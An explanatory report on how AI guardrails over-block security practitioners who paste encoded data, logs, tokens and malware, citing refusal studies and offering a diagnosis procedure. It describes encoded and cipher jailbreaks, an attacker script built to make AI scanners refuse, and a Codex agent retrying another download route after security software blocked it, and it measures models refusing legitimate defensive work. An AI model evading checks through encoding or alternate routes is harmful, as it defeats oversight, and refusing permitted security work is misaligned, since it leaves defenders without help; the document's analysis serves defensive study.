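# How AI security guardrails wrongly block technical users who handle encoded data

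## What guardrails check and what technical users send them

An AI guardrail is any mechanism that, for safety or security reasons, stops or changes how an AI system handles a request. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and other companies that offer large AI models use guardrails to keep those models from helping with cyberattacks, weapons and other serious harm. Guardrails sometimes stop legitimate work too. This over-blocking can be a refusal, a block, a switch to a weaker model or a restriction on the user's account.

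People who do security work have particular reason to expect their requests to be flagged. In *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, Anthropic says its Fable models can help with routine cybersecurity tasks but tells users they "should expect high fallback rates". A fallback hands a flagged request to a less capable model. Much of the data these users handle is encoded in a form that people cannot read directly, such as base64, hex or a signed token. Most published measurements of over-blocking cover security work in general, and very few measure encoded data separately.

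### The layers a request passes through

Providers layer several guardrails because each one misses things. The innermost layer is the model's own training, which teaches it to decline certain requests. Strictly speaking, a refusal is the model declining because of this training. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), this training teaches Claude to recognize attempts to produce malicious code. When the model refuses, the user usually sees an ordinary prose reply, perhaps with an offer to help with something narrower.

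A safety classifier is an AI system, separate from the main model and usually smaller, that scans requests or outputs and flags those it classifies as harmful. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers that run during the conversation and stop the model from responding when they detect a potentially harmful cybersecurity task or output. On the Fable models, according to Anthropic, they check files, stored memory, web search results and content from connected services as well as the user's latest message, so text the user never typed can cause a block. For example, a developer's innocent question about a project folder may be blocked because of a file she has never opened.

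What she sees next depends on how she reached the model. By default, Anthropic's apps fall back to a less capable Opus model, which answers the same request. A notice announces the switch, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. If she has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses until she edits the message or sends it to another model. When a program calls the model through the API, a classifier block arrives as a normal response with HTTP 200, the web's success code, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. One field gives "refusal" as the reason the output stopped, and another names the policy area, such as "cyber". Software that checks only for error codes will treat the empty reply as a success. A block can also come partway through an answer, in which case Anthropic advises developers to discard the partial text.

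Users cannot always easily tell whether the model or a classifier declined a request. In earlier documentation, Anthropic listed three forms this could take: a "refusal" stop reason for classifier blocks, a 400 error for input that failed validation, and plain text when the model itself declined. It also announced that later versions of the API would combine them. In its guide to Fable 5, Anthropic explains that the model's refusals and the classifiers' blocks share a stop reason, and directs developers to the category field to learn which classifier fired.

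Some guardrails alter or delay a response rather than block it outright. Anthropic's 2025 account describes "response steering", in which extra instructions are added to the model's system prompt (the standing instructions that shape its behavior) when a classifier detects possible spam or malware. The user still gets an answer and may never learn of the change. OpenAI delays some requests to its GPT-5.6 models while it runs "additional safety checks". A message tells the user about the checks and offers a retry on a faster, weaker model. After the checks, the answer either continues or is replaced by the notice "This content can't be shown".

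Prompt-injection detectors look for text that tries to make a model follow instructions its operator never gave, often from inside a document or web page. Microsoft's detector, Prompt Shields, scans both what users type and third-party documents, and the customer chooses whether a detection blocks the request or only adds an annotation to the response. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" that lets it act without asking permission at every step. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a probe scans the output of tools, such as file contents and fetched pages, and puts a warning beside anything suspicious before the agent reads it. A separate classifier vets the agent's actions. After three denials in a row, or twenty in total, the system stops the agent and hands control to the human, or ends the process if no human is present. Sessions can also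 stop in Anthropic's hosted agents, where a refused turn ends and the session goes idle, according to the company's *Handle streaming refusals*.

Filters for secrets and credentials are meant to prevent leaks, so they apply whether or not a request is harmful. The user's employer often runs them in a gateway between its staff and the AI provider. TrueFoundry sells one that detects API keys, access tokens, private keys and "high-entropy" (random-looking) strings, and it can block requests that contain them. LiteLLM's *Secret Detection/Redaction (Enterprise-only)* describes a gentler method, in which the gateway replaces the key with the word REDACTED and sends the rest of the request on. Developers already know such filters from the code-hosting service GitHub, which blocks code uploads that contain credentials and explains why. Encoding a key in base64 does not always get it past the scanner,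 because GitHub also scans for the base64 versions of some tokens, according to its *About secret scanning patterns*.

The outermost layer of guardrails applies to the account. Anthropic investigates patterns of violations and may issue warnings or, in severe cases, close an account. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes automated monitoring that can temporarily cut off access to its most cyber-capable models once suspicious activity passes a threshold. Requests then return the error code `cyber_policy`. If a customer has not given each of its end users a separate identifier, the whole organization may lose access because of one person's traffic. In the same document, OpenAI acknowledges that legitimate security research or defensive work "may occasionally be flagged". As a milder measure, OpenAI may respond to a run of flagged requests by applying its additional checks to everything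 the account sends to certain GPT-5.6 models, including requests unrelated to security.

### What technical users send

Computers store data as bytes, groups of eight bits, but many systems for transferring data were built to carry only plain text. Base64 and hex let these systems carry any data by writing its bytes with a small set of ordinary characters. *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006) sets out the internet standard for both.

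One of the standard's own test strings, `Zm9vYmFy`, is the base64 encoding of "foobar", a nonsense word that programmers use as filler. Each base64 character stands for a number from 0 to 63, which takes six bits to write. The first four characters, Z, m, 9 and v, stand for 25, 38, 61 and 47, or 011001, 100110, 111101 and 101111 in binary. Joining these 24 bits and splitting them into three groups of eight gives 102, 111 and 111, the codes for the letters f, o and o. The other four characters decode to b, a and r in the same way.

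Hex is simpler because each byte becomes two characters from 0–9 and A–F. "foobar" becomes `666F6F626172` in hex, where 66 is f, 6F is o, 62 is b, 61 is a and 72 is r.

Encoding changes how data looks without using a password or key, so anyone who recognizes the format can reverse it, whereas encryption keeps data from people who lack the key. Josefsson warned that base encoding "does not provide any computational confidentiality" and gave the example of a user who copies out a network exchange to get help with some other problem and reveals her password, because she does not realize that the encoding leaves it exposed. People now paste the same kind of exchange into AI chats.

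Signed web tokens use base64. Websites and apps pass these tokens around to record who a user is and what that user may do. *JSON Web Token (JWT)* (Jones, Bradley and Sakimura, 2015) gives the format for signed tokens as three parts separated by periods. The first part of its worked example is the header, `eyJ0eXAiOiJKV1QiLA0KICJhbGciOiJIUzI1NiJ9`, which, once decoded, identifies the token as a JWT signed with an algorithm called HS256. The payload comes next. It names the issuer as "joe", gives an expiry time, and sets a claim named `is_root` to true. The last part is the signature, which a server computes from the other two with a secret key so that it can detect any later change to them. Anyone can read the header and payload without a key. A developer whose login requests keep failing will often decode the token first. In this example, she would see that the token has expired, since its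 expiry time is 1300819380 seconds after the start of 1970, which falls in March 2011.

A log line is a program's record of one event. An invented line from a web server might look like this:

`203.0.113.7 - - [03/Nov/2026:09:14:22 +0000] "GET /report?data=Zm9vYmFy HTTP/1.1" 200 512`

The log line gives the visitor's network address, the time, the requested page, the server's status code and the size of the reply. Web addresses can also contain encoded data, and the page request here includes "foobar" in base64. Logs run to thousands or millions of such lines, which is a good reason to give them to an AI system.

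A malware sample is a copy of a malicious program that someone keeps to study it. Most samples are binary files, so an analyst who wants to discuss one in a text chat has to paste it as hex or base64, or paste the output of a tool that turns it back into something like source code.

Technical users handle each kind of material in their ordinary work. Developers debugging an API work with tokens and with request bodies that contain base64-encoded images or files. Email attachments also travel in base64, so a mail administrator or an analyst checking suspected phishing has to decode them to see what arrived. Engineers who repair corrupted data or work on devices usually view files and network packets in hex. Someone investigating an intrusion may need all these kinds of material within an hour, starting with a line in a log, decoding a command inside it, and ending with the sample that the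 command fetched.

### Four outcomes and four rates

A yes-or-no classifier has four possible outcomes. Flagging a harmful request is a true positive, and letting a harmless one through is a true negative. Letting a harmful request through is a false negative, and flagging a harmless one is a false positive.

Suppose a classifier screens 200 requests, of which 20 are in fact harmful:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
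|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 16 (true positives) | 4 (false negatives) | 20 |
| Harmless | 9 (false positives) | 171 (true negatives) | 180 |
| Total | 25 | 175 | 200 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the classifier flags (9 of 180, or 5%). The trigger rate is the share of all requests that it flags (25 of 200, or 12.5%). Some companies count sessions instead of requests. The base rate is the share of all requests that are harmful (20 of 200, or 10%). Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful (16 of 25, or 64%).

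These numbers are easy to mix up. The same nine wrongly flagged requests could be truthfully reported by a company as only 5% of harmless requests and by a critic as 36% of the classifier's flags. Precision also depends heavily on the base rate, the share of requests that are harmful, and drops fast when that share is below one in ten.

Anthropic's auto mode classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a test on 10,000 tool calls by the company's own staff. It missed 17% of the dangerous actions in a separate set of 52. Both rates are for a coding agent's actions, with no separate rate for encoded data.

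A company may also accept false positives on purpose. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for probably harmless requests that it sets a classifier to block so that fewer harmful ones get through. It still counts these blocks as false positives.

### Two uses of encoding

Providers have reason to be wary of encoded data, because a harmful request in base64 contains none of the words that would identify it as harmful in plain English, yet a capable model may be able to decode it and comply. Microsoft lists "Encoding Attacks" as a separate class among the attacks that Prompt Shields looks for in both users' messages and documents. In one of its two sample attacks, a user asks to "only talk in URL encoding", the scheme that web addresses use for special characters.

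Yet Microsoft uses encoding for defense in the same product. An optional feature called Spotlighting converts third-party documents to base64 before the model reads them, to signal that the model should trust them less than the user's instructions. Microsoft warns that this occasionally makes the model mention base64 to a user who never asked about it.

Security work in general has the same difficulty because much of it is dual use, meaning useful to both defenders and attackers. Anthropic's list of what the Fable 5 classifiers should and should not stop treats debugging, log analysis and malware reverse engineering (working out what a finished program does) as harmless, and developing or debugging malware as prohibited. An analyst who steps through a malware sample in a debugger to learn how it behaves is doing permitted reverse engineering, but the work can resemble prohibited malware debugging.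 For riskier dual-use tasks, such as penetration testing, Anthropic writes that whether a request is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing the work and under what authorization. A base64 string contains neither fact, so a classifier has to judge from the surrounding context.

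## Why encoded data and security material are flagged

A hash, a question about malware and an expired login token can each trigger a block for a different reason. Identifying the reason matters because a fix for one cause often doesn't work for another.

### Text that looks random

Some guardrails flag text that does not resemble ordinary language, because attackers send such text. Some jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to break its rules) contain strings, produced by an optimization program, that look like noise to a person. Others write a harmful request in cipher. A filter for unusual text doesn't decode anything, so it is fast and takes little compute, but it also cannot distinguish a harmless string from a harmful one of the same shape.

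Entropy, one measure of how unusual a string is, depends on how evenly the text spreads over the characters it uses. A character that makes up a share p of the text contributes −p log₂ p, and the sum over the distinct characters is the entropy in bits per character. In "foobar", the letter o has a share of one third and the other four letters have one sixth each, which gives 2.25 bits. The base64 form, `Zm9vYmFy`, has 2.75 bits because only one character repeats. The hex form, `666F6F626172`, has 1.96 bits because half of it is the digit 6.

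In longer samples, English prose has a little over 4 bits of entropy per character. Random base64 approaches 6 bits, the most that 64 characters allow, and random hex approaches 4. Keys and hashes look random by design, so their entropy is close to the maximum for their format. An entropy filter flags text that scores above or below a set level, or outside a set range.

A perplexity filter instead uses a language model, which gives each token (a word or part of one) a probability based on the tokens before it. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) defines the logarithm of the perplexity as the average of −log p over all the tokens, where p is each token's probability. If every token had a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity would be 10, and at 1 in 1,000 it would be 1,000. Ordinary sentences score low because each word helps to predict the next.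 In a hash, the earlier characters don't help to predict the later ones. Minified code, which a tool has shortened by removing spaces and cutting names down to a letter or two, keeps its grammar but loses the words that made it predictable.

Whether a filter wrongly blocks encoded data depends largely on the sample that the developer uses to set the threshold. The same study chose the lowest threshold that let through all its original prompts. A company that did this with everyday chat messages would not learn how the filter handles hex dumps. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (2025) treats high perplexity as a sign of possible encoded input and adds a cleaning step that removes base64 from the prompt. With such a step, a user may get an answer that ignores the data she pasted, instead of a block.

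In *Broken-Token* (2025), Shaked Zychlinski and Yuval Kainan of the software company JFrog use a still simpler measure, the average number of characters per token. The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, has single tokens for common words but builds unfamiliar strings from short pieces. In one example from the paper, an English passage of 613 characters takes 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. The same passage in a simple letter-shift cipher takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token.

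Zychlinski and Kainan took about 20,000 English prompts, most of them ordinary, and made five encoded copies of each. With thresholds between 2.69 and 2.92 characters per token, the filter distinguished the base64 copies from the plain prompts with at least 99.4% accuracy. That figure measures how well the filter detects encoding, not harm, so a company that blocked on this signal alone would also block almost every harmless base64 message. They also suggest sliding a window of a few tokens along the text, which could pick out one encoded value in an otherwise readable log. Their test had no separate group of hashes, keys or minified code.

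Statistical filters can wrongly flag text even when nothing in it is encoded. Singh's undated post *My LLM Security System Thought Academic Papers Were Hacker Attacks* describes a home-made detector that flagged 54 of 75 harmless academic, legal and financial texts, largely because of Greek letters, citation brackets and equations. After Singh switched off part of the check for text that was at least 65% letters, the detector flagged only 5. One developer's test of one tool proves little about commercial products, but it shows how narrow such a fix can be. Only 6 of the 16 hex characters are letters, so random hex averages 37.5% letters and would not qualify for the exemption.

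This cause is likely when a guardrail blocks different questions about the same strings. For example, a developer pastes two checksums and asks why they differ, and the guardrail blocks the request. She then asks only which algorithm produced them, and it blocks that request too.

The best evidence on base64 itself comes from *SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a scanner for skill files, documents that tell AI coding agents how to do particular tasks. The scanner first searches a file for 530 suspicious patterns, then passes any matches to an AI model for a verdict. The patterns alone matched 406 of 1,500 harmless files (27.1%). After the model's verdict, the scanner still wrongly flagged an average of 17 files (1.1%), mainly because of base64 in code examples and API documentation. The pattern for encoded payloads matched these strings, and the model upheld the match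 when the surrounding text did not make a harmless purpose clear.

### The same harmless request, plain and encoded

A model may also refuse encoded text because of its own training. Measuring this requires sending the same harmless requests in plain and encoded form, which few researchers have done. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked eleven papers on disguised attacks and two test sets that measure unnecessary refusals. Only one of the thirteen reported how often harmless encoded requests were wrongly flagged. In that paper, Handa and colleagues made 50 harmful requests safe while keeping the alarming words, then encoded them with five ciphers. In the worst case, a model wrongly flagged 40% of them.

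Zhang and colleagues used 100 harmless requests and swapped some of the Latin letters for Cyrillic letters that look the same. Before each request they put a line announcing the encoding. To separate the effect of that line from the effect of the letters, they also sent the requests with the line but with no letters changed. The four models refused these shares of the harmless requests:

| Model | Plain | Plain, with the announcement | Encoded, with the announcement |
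|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 11% | 12% | 33% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 16% | 46% | 50% |
| Mistral 7B | 1% | 12% | 64% |

Most of the rise on Llama and Tülu came from the announcement alone, with no letters changed, while on Qwen and Mistral it came mainly from changing the letters.

The study counted replies as refusals even if they merely repeated the request or had nothing to do with it. Two annotators estimated that such replies made up 63% and 49% of the refusals, so in many cases the models failed to help without actually declining. Refusal rates also varied with the encoding. With a mathematical bold alphabet instead, Llama refused 41% of the harmless requests, but Qwen refused only 9% and Tülu 6%.

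All four models are small and open. The study has no result for base64 because none of them could read it. No study appears to have compared how a current commercial model treats the same harmless material in plain text and in base64 or hex, so the size of the effect for most technical users is unknown.

The evidence that encoding itself triggers flagging is less clear for separate safety classifiers. *Unread or Unenforced* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence that two open classifiers blocked prompts just for looking encoded. One blocked 23% of harmless prompts in plain text and 29–42% in altered forms, while the other blocked 45% in plain text and 5–29% in altered forms.

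### Security vocabulary

Some blocks are triggered by the wording of a plain-English question, not by encoded data. An administrator protecting her backups has good reason to ask, "How does this ransomware delete backups?" But the same words appear in harmful requests, and a guardrail that gives them too much weight will block her. A block on a short, readable question with no file, log or long conversation attached suggests this cause.

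Keyword rules are the simplest example of the problem. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested a matcher whose patterns covered phrases typical of attacks on AI models, including mentions of encoding. On a general test set, it caught only 3.5% of the attacks and wrongly flagged nothing. But it flagged 22.9% of 1,472 harmless prompts about security, system prompts and related subjects. A rule that rarely flags everyday traffic can therefore still frequently flag harmless prompts from people who work in security.

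Skill-file scanners have the same fault. Yang and colleagues ran two existing scanners on their 1,500 harmless files. At the settings that gave each scanner its best overall score, one flagged 50.4% of the files and the other flagged 17.4%. The researchers attribute this to the scanners matching security vocabulary in ordinary documentation. Such wording can also affect whether models themselves refuse a request.

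### Attack text read as an instruction

Analysts often need help with text that an attacker wrote. For example, a web server's log may record a visitor's attempt to give instructions to the company's chatbot. When the analyst asks an AI model to summarize the log, a prompt-injection detector flags that text as an instruction to the model. This is the likely cause of a block if the notice mentions prompt injection or a jailbreak, or if the block comes only after the user attaches a file or an agent opens one.

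Researchers have mostly studied a milder version of the problem, in which a harmless sentence contains words that are common in attacks. Li and Liu (2024) called this over-defense in *InjecGuard* and built a set of test sentences, NotInject, to measure it. They compared word frequencies in attacks and harmless prompts and picked out the words that ranked much higher in the attacks. A language model and three people with security expertise then removed words that did not belong on the list. The model wrote 339 harmless sentences containing one, two or three of the remaining words, in equal numbers, and people checked the results.

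Because every sentence in NotInject is harmless, every flag is a false positive. The paper also tested the same detectors on real attacks from other collections:

| Detector | NotInject sentences flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 94.7% | 91.5% |
| Fmops | 94.4% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 48.6% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 77.4% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 53.2% |
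| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 28.3% |

Three of these detectors flagged nearly everything that contained a trigger word. ProtectAI's detector flagged the question "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?" because it gave far too much weight to "ignore". Llama Guard 3, a general safety classifier, made almost no such mistakes but missed most of the attacks.

In one training experiment, Li and Liu added attack examples in 17 formats, including JSON, base64, configuration files and log files. Their detector then caught 76.0% of attacks, up from 70.2%, but it also flagged 35.7% of the NotInject sentences, up from 24.8%. To reduce these false positives, they tested every token in the detector's vocabulary individually and retrained the detector with 1,000 harmless sentences built around the tokens it had flagged. The false positive rate fell to the 12.7% shown in the table.

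Newer systems do much better on NotInject. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), two guard models, LLaDA-Guard and ShieldGemma, flagged none of the sentences. The worst performer, Granite, flagged 1.8% of sentences with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. However, *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports a detector whose false positives on the 339 sentences rose from 3 to 13 when its developers added a component.

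Detectors that wrongly flag few NotInject prompts can still wrongly flag many harder ones. Of the 1,472 harmless prompts in PIDS-Bench, Shire and Kim selected 872 by topic from public collections and wrote the other 600 to resemble attacks. Their best detector wrongly flagged only 1.2% of everyday harmless prompts, but 31% of the security-related prompts from public collections and 48% of the prompts they wrote. ProtectAI's detector flagged 22% of the whole set, and another off-the-shelf detector, DeBERTa-PI, flagged 80%.

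Changing the format of harmless prompts from this set led to more false positives. The researchers wrapped the prompts in JSON, buried them in other text or put an official-looking prefix in front. Their best detector flagged 81% of these versions, ProtectAI's flagged 45% and DeBERTa-PI flagged all of them. The figures combine the three changes, so they don't show the rate for JSON alone. The stress test also used deliberately difficult material, and a company's normal traffic would produce far fewer false positives.

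When Shire and Kim added harmless look-alikes to the training data, the detectors almost stopped flagging the prompts the researchers had written but still flagged many of the public ones. A detector can therefore pass its developer's test for over-defense and still block real users.

NotInject and the 1,472 harmless prompts in PIDS-Bench exclude text that tries to give a model orders, so neither set covers an analyst whose log quotes a real attack. In that case, the detector correctly finds an attack in the text but mistakenly blocks the person examining it.

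Attackers have begun to exploit this weakness. *GuardBreaker* (2026), published on WeLiveSecurity, the news site of the security company ESET, describes a malicious script that a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine. The script contained text that did nothing when the program ran but was meant to make an AI scanner refuse to continue before it reached the malicious part. An analyst may recognize this tactic when the AI refuses over a subject unrelated to her question. Such a refusal is a reason to examine the file more closely, and an automated system should never record an unfinished scan as a clean result.

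### Tokens and credentials

Credential filters look for strings shaped like secrets, such as a known prefix followed by a fixed number of characters, and some also check entropy. The shape does not show whether the secret still works. The expired example in the JSON Web Token standard does not give access to anything, but it has the same form as a live login token. A developer who pastes it to ask what the middle part means may set off the filter.

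When a secret filter causes the error, the message often comes from the employer's gateway instead of the AI provider, and it may name the type of secret. If the filter redacts the secret instead of blocking the request, the model's answer may mention a missing or masked value. Changing the question makes no difference while the secret is still in the input.

There seems to be no published false positive rate for credential filters on AI traffic. The nearest figure is from SkillGate, where 27.1% of harmless skill files matched at least one pattern. Of SkillGate's patterns, 44 are for access to credentials. One of these matches any mention of the file where Amazon's cloud tools keep their keys, so a harmless setup guide could match it. Yang and colleagues do not report how many of the matches came from the credential patterns.

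Security software on the user's computer can also stop an AI agent. These programs look for behavior typical of intruders, and coding agents now do some of the same things. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* covers one week of data from Windows computers in June 2026. Of the blocks caused by AI agents' activity, counted per machine, 56.2% fell under rules about access to credentials and 28.8% under rules about running programs. The credential rule triggered most often protects login data stored in web browsers. In one case, Claude Code triggered this rule through a browser automation add-on, with a command that also converted data to and from base64.

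Another rule, more than five years old, looks for commands in PowerShell, a Windows scripting language, that attackers have disguised with a particular kind of text formatting. AI agents now write commands with similar formatting, and Sophos has adjusted the rule to reduce false positives. In a third case, the software blocked OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, from downloading Python from the official Python website. Codex then tried another method, which the software also blocked. Human intruders also typically try one tool after another.

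These percentages are shares of rule hits. They can't be read as false positive rates because the analysis does not include counts of harmless hits or of agent actions that caused no alert. Sophos argues that some of the rules should keep firing, since decrypting browser passwords is risky whoever does it. A user can recognize this kind of block when a command fails on her computer and the security software logs it, but the AI provider reports no refusal.

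### Earlier messages in the conversation

A chat model doesn't store the conversation between messages, so the application resends the earlier messages with each new one. A classifier that scans the whole request rescans them each time, so something in the third message can cause a block at the tenth. For example, an analyst might discuss a malware sample for half an hour and then be blocked on a harmless request to put the findings in a table.

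In April 2026, after Anthropic introduced new cybersecurity protections, Claude Code users reported that even a simple follow-up could fail if earlier context had triggered the guardrail, so researchers had to start over. According to PiunikaWeb, a technology news site, the researcher Tim Becker tried to resume several exploit development sessions and got the same error each time. The site's report relies on posts by a handful of users, so it shows that the problem occurs but not how often.

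Encoded data makes the cause of a block harder to spot. A base64 string the user pasted an hour ago and forgot is still part of the request, as is any file an agent opened earlier in the conversation. If a question fails in the old conversation but works in a new one, that suggests the earlier content triggered the block.

### Finding the cause of a block

A blocked user, or an operator who runs an application for others, can narrow down the cause in three steps.

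1. Identify the layer that acted. An error from the company's gateway points to a credential filter or another of the employer's own rules, and an entry in the security software's log points to the computer itself. A stop reason with a policy category probably comes from the provider's classifier, and an ordinary prose refusal from the model itself.

2. List the content that the layer received. Besides the latest message, this may include files, memory, tool output and everything earlier in the conversation. Whatever entered the conversation just before the first block is the best place to start. Operators can do this reliably only if they log the full request, with suitable protection for any secrets in it.

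3. Ask the last question once in a clean session, with no history, files or memory. If it goes through, the cause is probably in the material left behind. If the block recurs, the cause is either the question itself or something that the application adds to every session, such as standing instructions. One attempt is enough, because repeated flags can lead to restrictions on the account.

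## Testing how often legitimate work is refused

Testers measure over-blocking by sending an AI system requests that experts consider harmless and counting how many it fails to answer properly. This gives a false positive rate for that set of requests. Researchers have run such tests on security work since 2024, nearly always with requests in plain text.

### The false refusal rate

Meta introduced the measure to cybersecurity with *CyberSecEval 2* (2024), a set of security tests for language models. The previous version tested only whether models refused to help with cyberattacks, but many such requests may be innocent. For example, someone who wants to scan a network's ports may be its administrator. Meta's researchers therefore added "borderline" requests, which sound malicious but are harmless, and defined a model's false refusal rate as the share of these it refused. Several models refused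 less than 15%, while CodeLlama-70B refused 70%. The researchers compared this rate with how often each model refused real attack requests, because a model that refuses nothing has a false refusal rate of zero.

Later tests also include harmless tasks. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of 13 collections of malicious coding requests, cites MOCHA, which pairs its malicious requests with ordinary programming problems. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) had agents attack harmless dummy servers that appeared under real web addresses. Refusal rates ranged from 3% to 100% across the eight models.

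### Defensive Refusal Bias

Researchers wrote the requests in those tests, but *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) uses real ones. Its 2,390 exchanges, each a single request and reply, come from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a US contest in which student teams defend running systems against professional attackers. Every request was part of a sanctioned defense, so the study counts every refusal as a mistake.

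The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. A program searched each reply for phrases such as "I'm unable to" or "could be misused for", and counted the reply as a refusal if it contained even one. The count combines flat refusals, refusals with an explanation, and vague answers that avoid the useful details.

| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All 2,390 | 12.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
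| GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.6% |
| With a security term | 30.5% |
| Without a security term | 11.2% |
| Stating authorization | 21.8% |
| Not stating authorization | 11.6% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

These rates are probably too high. Three of the researchers read 200 of the replies and judged 35% to be refusals, whereas the program had marked 50%. The program and the human majority agreed on 80% of the replies. Campbell and colleagues therefore describe their rates as upper bounds. According to the paper, the 12.2% figure already includes vague answers, although Campbell (2026) calls it "outright refusal" and writes that vague answers would push it higher in a blog post about the study, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*.

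The eleven security terms included "exploit", "payload", "shell" and "bypass". The models refused requests containing one of these terms 2.72 times as often as the rest. The published percentages fit only one set of counts, in which 118 requests contained a term and the models refused 36 of them. With those counts, the gap is too large to put down to chance. But the paper describes the two groups as "semantically equivalent" when they are different requests. A student who writes "payload" is more likely to be reverse-engineering malware than one who doesn't, so some of the gap may come from the task rather than the wording.

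The researchers' follow-up suggests that the models reacted to more than single words. They trained one program to predict refusals from the presence of security terms and authorization statements, and another to predict them from a numerical summary of the whole request's meaning. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the first scored 0.572 and the second 0.827. Deleting one alarming word from a request may therefore not be enough to get an answer.

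The figures by task are also easy to misread. A keyword search assigned each request to the first category it matched, and log analysis came last in the order, so a student's request for help finding malware in a log counted as malware analysis. The finding that the models never refused log analysis therefore excludes requests that mentioned malware, exploits, breaches, passwords or firewalls, which leaves out much of what security analysts look for in logs. System hardening, which means making a system's settings harder to attack, has the highest refusal rate at 43.8%, but the paper's text doesn't give the number of requests behind it, so the rate could come from just seven refusals in 16 requests.

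Students who stated their authorization, for example by writing that they were on the "blue team" (the defenders), were refused more often than those who didn't. Requests that included both such a statement and a security term were refused 50.0% of the time, against 28.7% for requests with a term alone. Judging by the percentages, the 50.0% is five refusals in ten requests. If the true rate were 28.7%, five or more refusals in ten would still happen by chance about one time in eight.

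The researchers removed the authorization from the refused requests and sent them again, to test whether the authorization itself had caused the refusals. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Llama had refused a student who wanted a program that would try default passwords on every web app in the network, to train a team for a "competition try-out". It answered the rewritten request, which called the event a "challenge".

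Part of that fall may be chance, because a model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time, and the paper doesn't report rerunning the unchanged requests. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, repeated harmless prompts that six models had refused once. Depending on the model, 2% to 15% of these prompts got both refusals and answers over four more attempts, and looser counting rules gave higher percentages.

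Campbell adds that the models seemed somewhat more willing to help when a defender described damage that had already happened, but he gives no figures.

Four limitations affect how far a company can apply the study's results today. The models date from 2024. Students in a contest may word their requests differently from professionals, and they may want things that a company's staff rarely need, such as a password-guessing program for training. The researchers searched for refusal phrases only in the text of replies, so they measured the models' trained refusals but not blocks by a separate classifier. They also did not vary encoding, so none of the rates can be applied to base64 or hex.

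### What newer measurements show

Classifiers now account for nearly all the over-blocking that researchers observe when they give security tasks to the leading closed models. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on three tasks for each of 430 pieces of vulnerable software. The tasks were to find and explain a flaw, to write a proof of concept showing that the flaw is real, and to write an exploit that uses the flaw to break in.

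The researchers counted all the explanations as safe and all the exploits as risky. Three security experts rated each proof of concept by how much of an attacker's remaining work it would save. Based on those ratings, 157 proofs of concept counted as safe, bringing the total number of safe requests to 587.

Five of the seven closed models, all from OpenAI or Anthropic, produced no proofs of concept or exploits and failed to help with 28% to 62% of the safe requests. Whether that is over-blocking depends partly on which proofs of concept should be allowed. Requests to explain a flaw are less open to dispute, and the five models differed widely on them. GPT-6 Astra refused 5 of the 430, while the published rates imply that Claude Opus 5.5 refused 209, or 49%. The three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, each refused at most 10 of all 1,290 requests, including the risky ones.

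Of the 5,614 refusals that Saebo and colleagues recorded for the closed models, 5,586 (99.5%) were content-filter stops or fallbacks to a weaker model, both by the provider. The other 28 came from the models themselves. The researchers ended a run as soon as a fallback began and counted it as a refusal, so an ordinary user might still have received an answer from the weaker model in those cases.

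On general prompts, refusals are split more evenly between the provider's classifier and the model itself. Jordan sent 7,664 prompts from public test sets to Claude Opus 5. The classifier stopped 794 of them, and the model refused another 790. Of the 5,914 prompts that the test sets' makers had labeled harmless, the classifier stopped 517, or 8.7%. Many of these prompts were written to look harmful, so the rate for everyday traffic should be lower.

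Some AI models now refuse log analysis, though rarely. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested AI agents on 31 questions about a defaced website and a ransomware infection, using a public set of logs in Splunk, a log search program. Each model attempted every question three times. Refusals affected 5 of the 93 runs with Claude Fable 5, 2 with Claude Opus 4.8 and none with the three GPT-5.6 models. A run counted as affected if a reply matched a list of refusal phrases or the provider reported a content filter, even if the run ended in a correct answer. In the same study, Fable 5 refused all 117 runs of a set of offensive hacking challenges before taking any action.

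Newer tests only partly confirm that stating one's authorization backfires. Saebo and colleagues repeated 50 of their tasks with four openings, in which the user claimed to be doing a class assignment, working on a company's security team, testing a client's systems or comparing AI models. Opus 5.5 helped with 53.4% of the safe requests without an opening and 37.0% to 50.7% with one. Three of the other four models hardly changed. The fourth, GPT-5.6 Terra, became more willing to help with risky requests.

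The effect may not be limited to security. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports that small models also refused more often when a prompt claimed legal authority. Anyone can make such a claim, which is one reason providers have begun to check users' identities instead.

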